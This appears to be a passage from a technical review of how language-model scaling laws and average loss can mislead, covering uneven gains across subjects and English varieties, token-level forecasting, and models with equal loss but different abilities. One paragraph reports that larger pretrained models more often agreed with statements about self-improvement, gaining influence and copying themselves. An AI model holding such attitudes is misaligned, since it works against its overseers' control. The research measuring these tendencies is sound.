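A correct forecast of the average can still be a poor guide to particular kinds of text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three collections of text, with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. They assumed that the error on each kind of text falls as a power of compute. The ratio between two errors is then also a power law:

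error on one group / error on a reference group = g × F^d

F is compute, g sets the initial gap, and d is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If d is negative, the group catches up with the reference group. If d is positive, the group falls further behind, even if its own error is still decreasing.

On MMLU, the gaps between academic subjects narrowed. With one of the three training collections, the hundredfold increase in compute reduced the loss on science and technology questions from 2.45 to 1.56 and the loss on humanities questions from 3.16 to 1.61. The humanities loss was 29% higher at first and 3% higher at the end. Held and colleagues describe this as convergence towards equal performance. But a power law doesn't level off at equality, and extending this one would make the humanities loss the lower of the two after roughly another doubling of compute. We can't tell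 from the small models whether the gap would stay closed or reopen in the other direction.

Some varieties of English fell further behind American English as compute increased. Held and colleagues compared the loss on samples of written English from ten countries with the loss on American English. With every tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English gained 0.3% to 0.5% relative to American English, depending on the training text. Singaporean English stayed roughly level, Nigerian English lost 0.3% to 0.8% and Sri Lankan English lost 0.5% to 0.9%. With one training collection, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a percentage point of each other, but at 10^20 FLOPs Nigerian English was about 5% behind and Singaporean English about 2%. Varieties with more English speakers online tended to improve faster (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84), probably because the training text contained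 more writing in those varieties.

If Nigerian English made up 0.1% of the test text, a 5% higher loss on that part would raise the average loss by only about 0.005%. A developer who looked only at the average would miss the increase, as they would a change in a single rare skill, even though it affects people who use Nigerian English.

Held and colleagues also measured how much probability their models gave to answers that express risky attitudes. Models trained with more compute gave more probability to agreeing with statements about self-improvement, gaining influence and copying themselves. For statements about scheming and resisting correction, the probability of agreeing stayed roughly level or fell, by at most 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. A single average risk score would have combined these different trends. The test measures pretrained models' agreement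 with statements, which may differ from their behaviour after post-training.

An average can also be harder to forecast when its parts improve at different rates. Suppose 90% of the test text belongs to a group whose reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.2, and the other 10% to a group whose reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. Both start with a reducible loss of 1 nat. After a millionfold increase in compute, the loss is 0.06 nats for the first group and 0.50 for the second, so the average is 0.107. The slow group now accounts for 47% of the remaining reducible loss, up from 10%. A forecaster who extended the average's initial slope on a log-log plot would have predicted 0.078. The curve is smooth, but it flattens as the slow group's share of the loss grows.

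### What single-token losses add

Two models can have the same average loss and do well on different tokens. If one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.37 at each of four positions, its average loss is 1.0. Another model that gives 0.90 at three positions and 0.025 at the fourth has the same average loss, but it probably lacks the ability needed to predict the fourth token.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tests whether such differences help to forecast task scores. Michael Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the histories of 144 training runs from the DataDecide collection. For a new run, NeuNeu receives the task scores from the first 20% of training and the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 pieces of text. It then predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

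NeuNeu's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard method, a logistic curve that converts average loss into a score. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curve the true average loss at each future point, so none of its error came from a bad forecast of the loss. When predicting which of two runs would finish with the better score, NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic curve 63.7%.

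Hu and colleagues then trained two more versions of the network. One received only the earlier scores, and the other also received average probabilities. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the tests.

| Test | Logistic curve with true average loss | Network with earlier scores only | Network with average probabilities | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
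| ARC Easy (science questions) | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

Hu and colleagues attribute about 90% of the reduction in error to replacing the logistic curve with a network that could use the run's earlier scores, and 10% to the single-token probabilities. Averaging therefore discards useful information, but this is a minor part of why NeuNeu beats the logistic curve.

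Adding average probabilities made the forecasts worse on most tests. The network probably learned a connection between average probability and scores in its training runs that didn't hold for new runs. The worse forecasts can't mean that the average contains misleading information, because an ideal forecaster could ignore it.

These forecasts are also easier to make than predictions of a model's abilities before training begins, because they continue a run that has already used a fifth of its compute, and the early scores reflect that run's data, settings and luck. The Delphi forecasts covered a much larger increase in compute and used no measurements from the large run. All 66 tasks are classification tests, so the results don't show whether NeuNeu could predict when a model will start to solve problems like those in GSM8K.

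### Equal loss and unequal abilities

Studies seem to disagree on whether average loss determines a model's abilities. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced models with nearly equal losses but different task scores. They used artificial text so they could calculate the irreducible loss exactly. They trained the models to fill in missing tokens, then trained a simple classifier to predict grammatical information from each model's internal activity.

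| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on task A | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an added goal of harming task scores | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of true probabilities has the lowest possible loss but the worst scores, because it doesn't contain the grammatical information in a form that a simple classifier can use. Liu and colleagues also found that larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and that scores kept improving after the loss had stopped falling.

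Mayilvahanan and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion from over 6,000 checkpoints. When models had trained on the same text, their loss on ordinary text closely tracked their loss on the correct answers to test questions. The relationship followed a shifted power law:

task loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the irreducible losses on the text and the task, and K and κ are constants fitted to the checkpoints. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot, but changing the model's size, the learning rate or even the architecture hardly moved it. For example, the models trained on C4 and the Pile had almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, 3.29 and 3.32. But the Pile model had a lower loss on the correct answers to MMLU questions (4.46 against 5.33), and the C4 model had a lower loss on HellaSwag (2.95 against 3.26).

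Using the same training text can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also did so within each comparison. The two studies measured different things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the probabilities that models gave to answers, the same kind of output that the loss measures. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' internal activity or fine-tuned the whole model, so their scores also depended on how easily the model's knowledge could be used for another task. Their models were also close to the irreducible loss, where the loss can hardly improve but the internal activity can still change.

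Later results fit this explanation. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, models with similar pretraining losses sometimes scored differently, and in some groups a model with a lower loss did worse. By contrast, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that, without fine-tuning, a single curve relates loss to task performance across several model sizes and ways of expanding the training data. For five of the easier tests, this held for both average accuracy and the probabilities of correct answers.

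But there are exceptions even without fine-tuning. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts (the sub-networks a model chooses from for each token) while using the same number per token kept lowering the pretraining loss. Scores on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, improved as the loss fell. But on GSM8K, a mathematics test, the loss on correct answers fell and then rose, and accuracy could fall too. Among models with the same pretraining loss, those that used more experts per token were better at mathematics, and reinforcement learning afterwards didn't remove the difference.

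The quantization model suggests one explanation. If two models learn the same skills in the same order, the loss of each shows which skills it has. Training on different text changes the order. Extra experts may also change it, by helping a model store facts but not reason in several steps. Two models can then reach the same loss with different sets of skills. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but one could compare when dense and mixture-of-experts models learn to predict the same tokens.

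Loss is a poor way to compare models from different developers. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families on six hard reasoning tests. The average rank correlation between loss on general web text and test scores was 0.36. A combination of statistics from the models' predictions on worked solutions had a correlation of 0.81. The models differed in both pretraining text and post-training, so there was little reason to expect the same relationship between loss and ability in all of them.

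Within one project, developers can check whether the relationship holds before relying on it. Lourie and colleagues did this for two architectures by plotting small models' accuracy on several easy tests against pretraining loss. Both architectures followed the same trend. This check takes little compute, but it covers only the losses that small models reach. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, performance on GSM8K improved as the loss fell, but the relationship reversed once the loss dropped below a certain level. A developer who had checked only models above that level would have seen no sign of the reversal.
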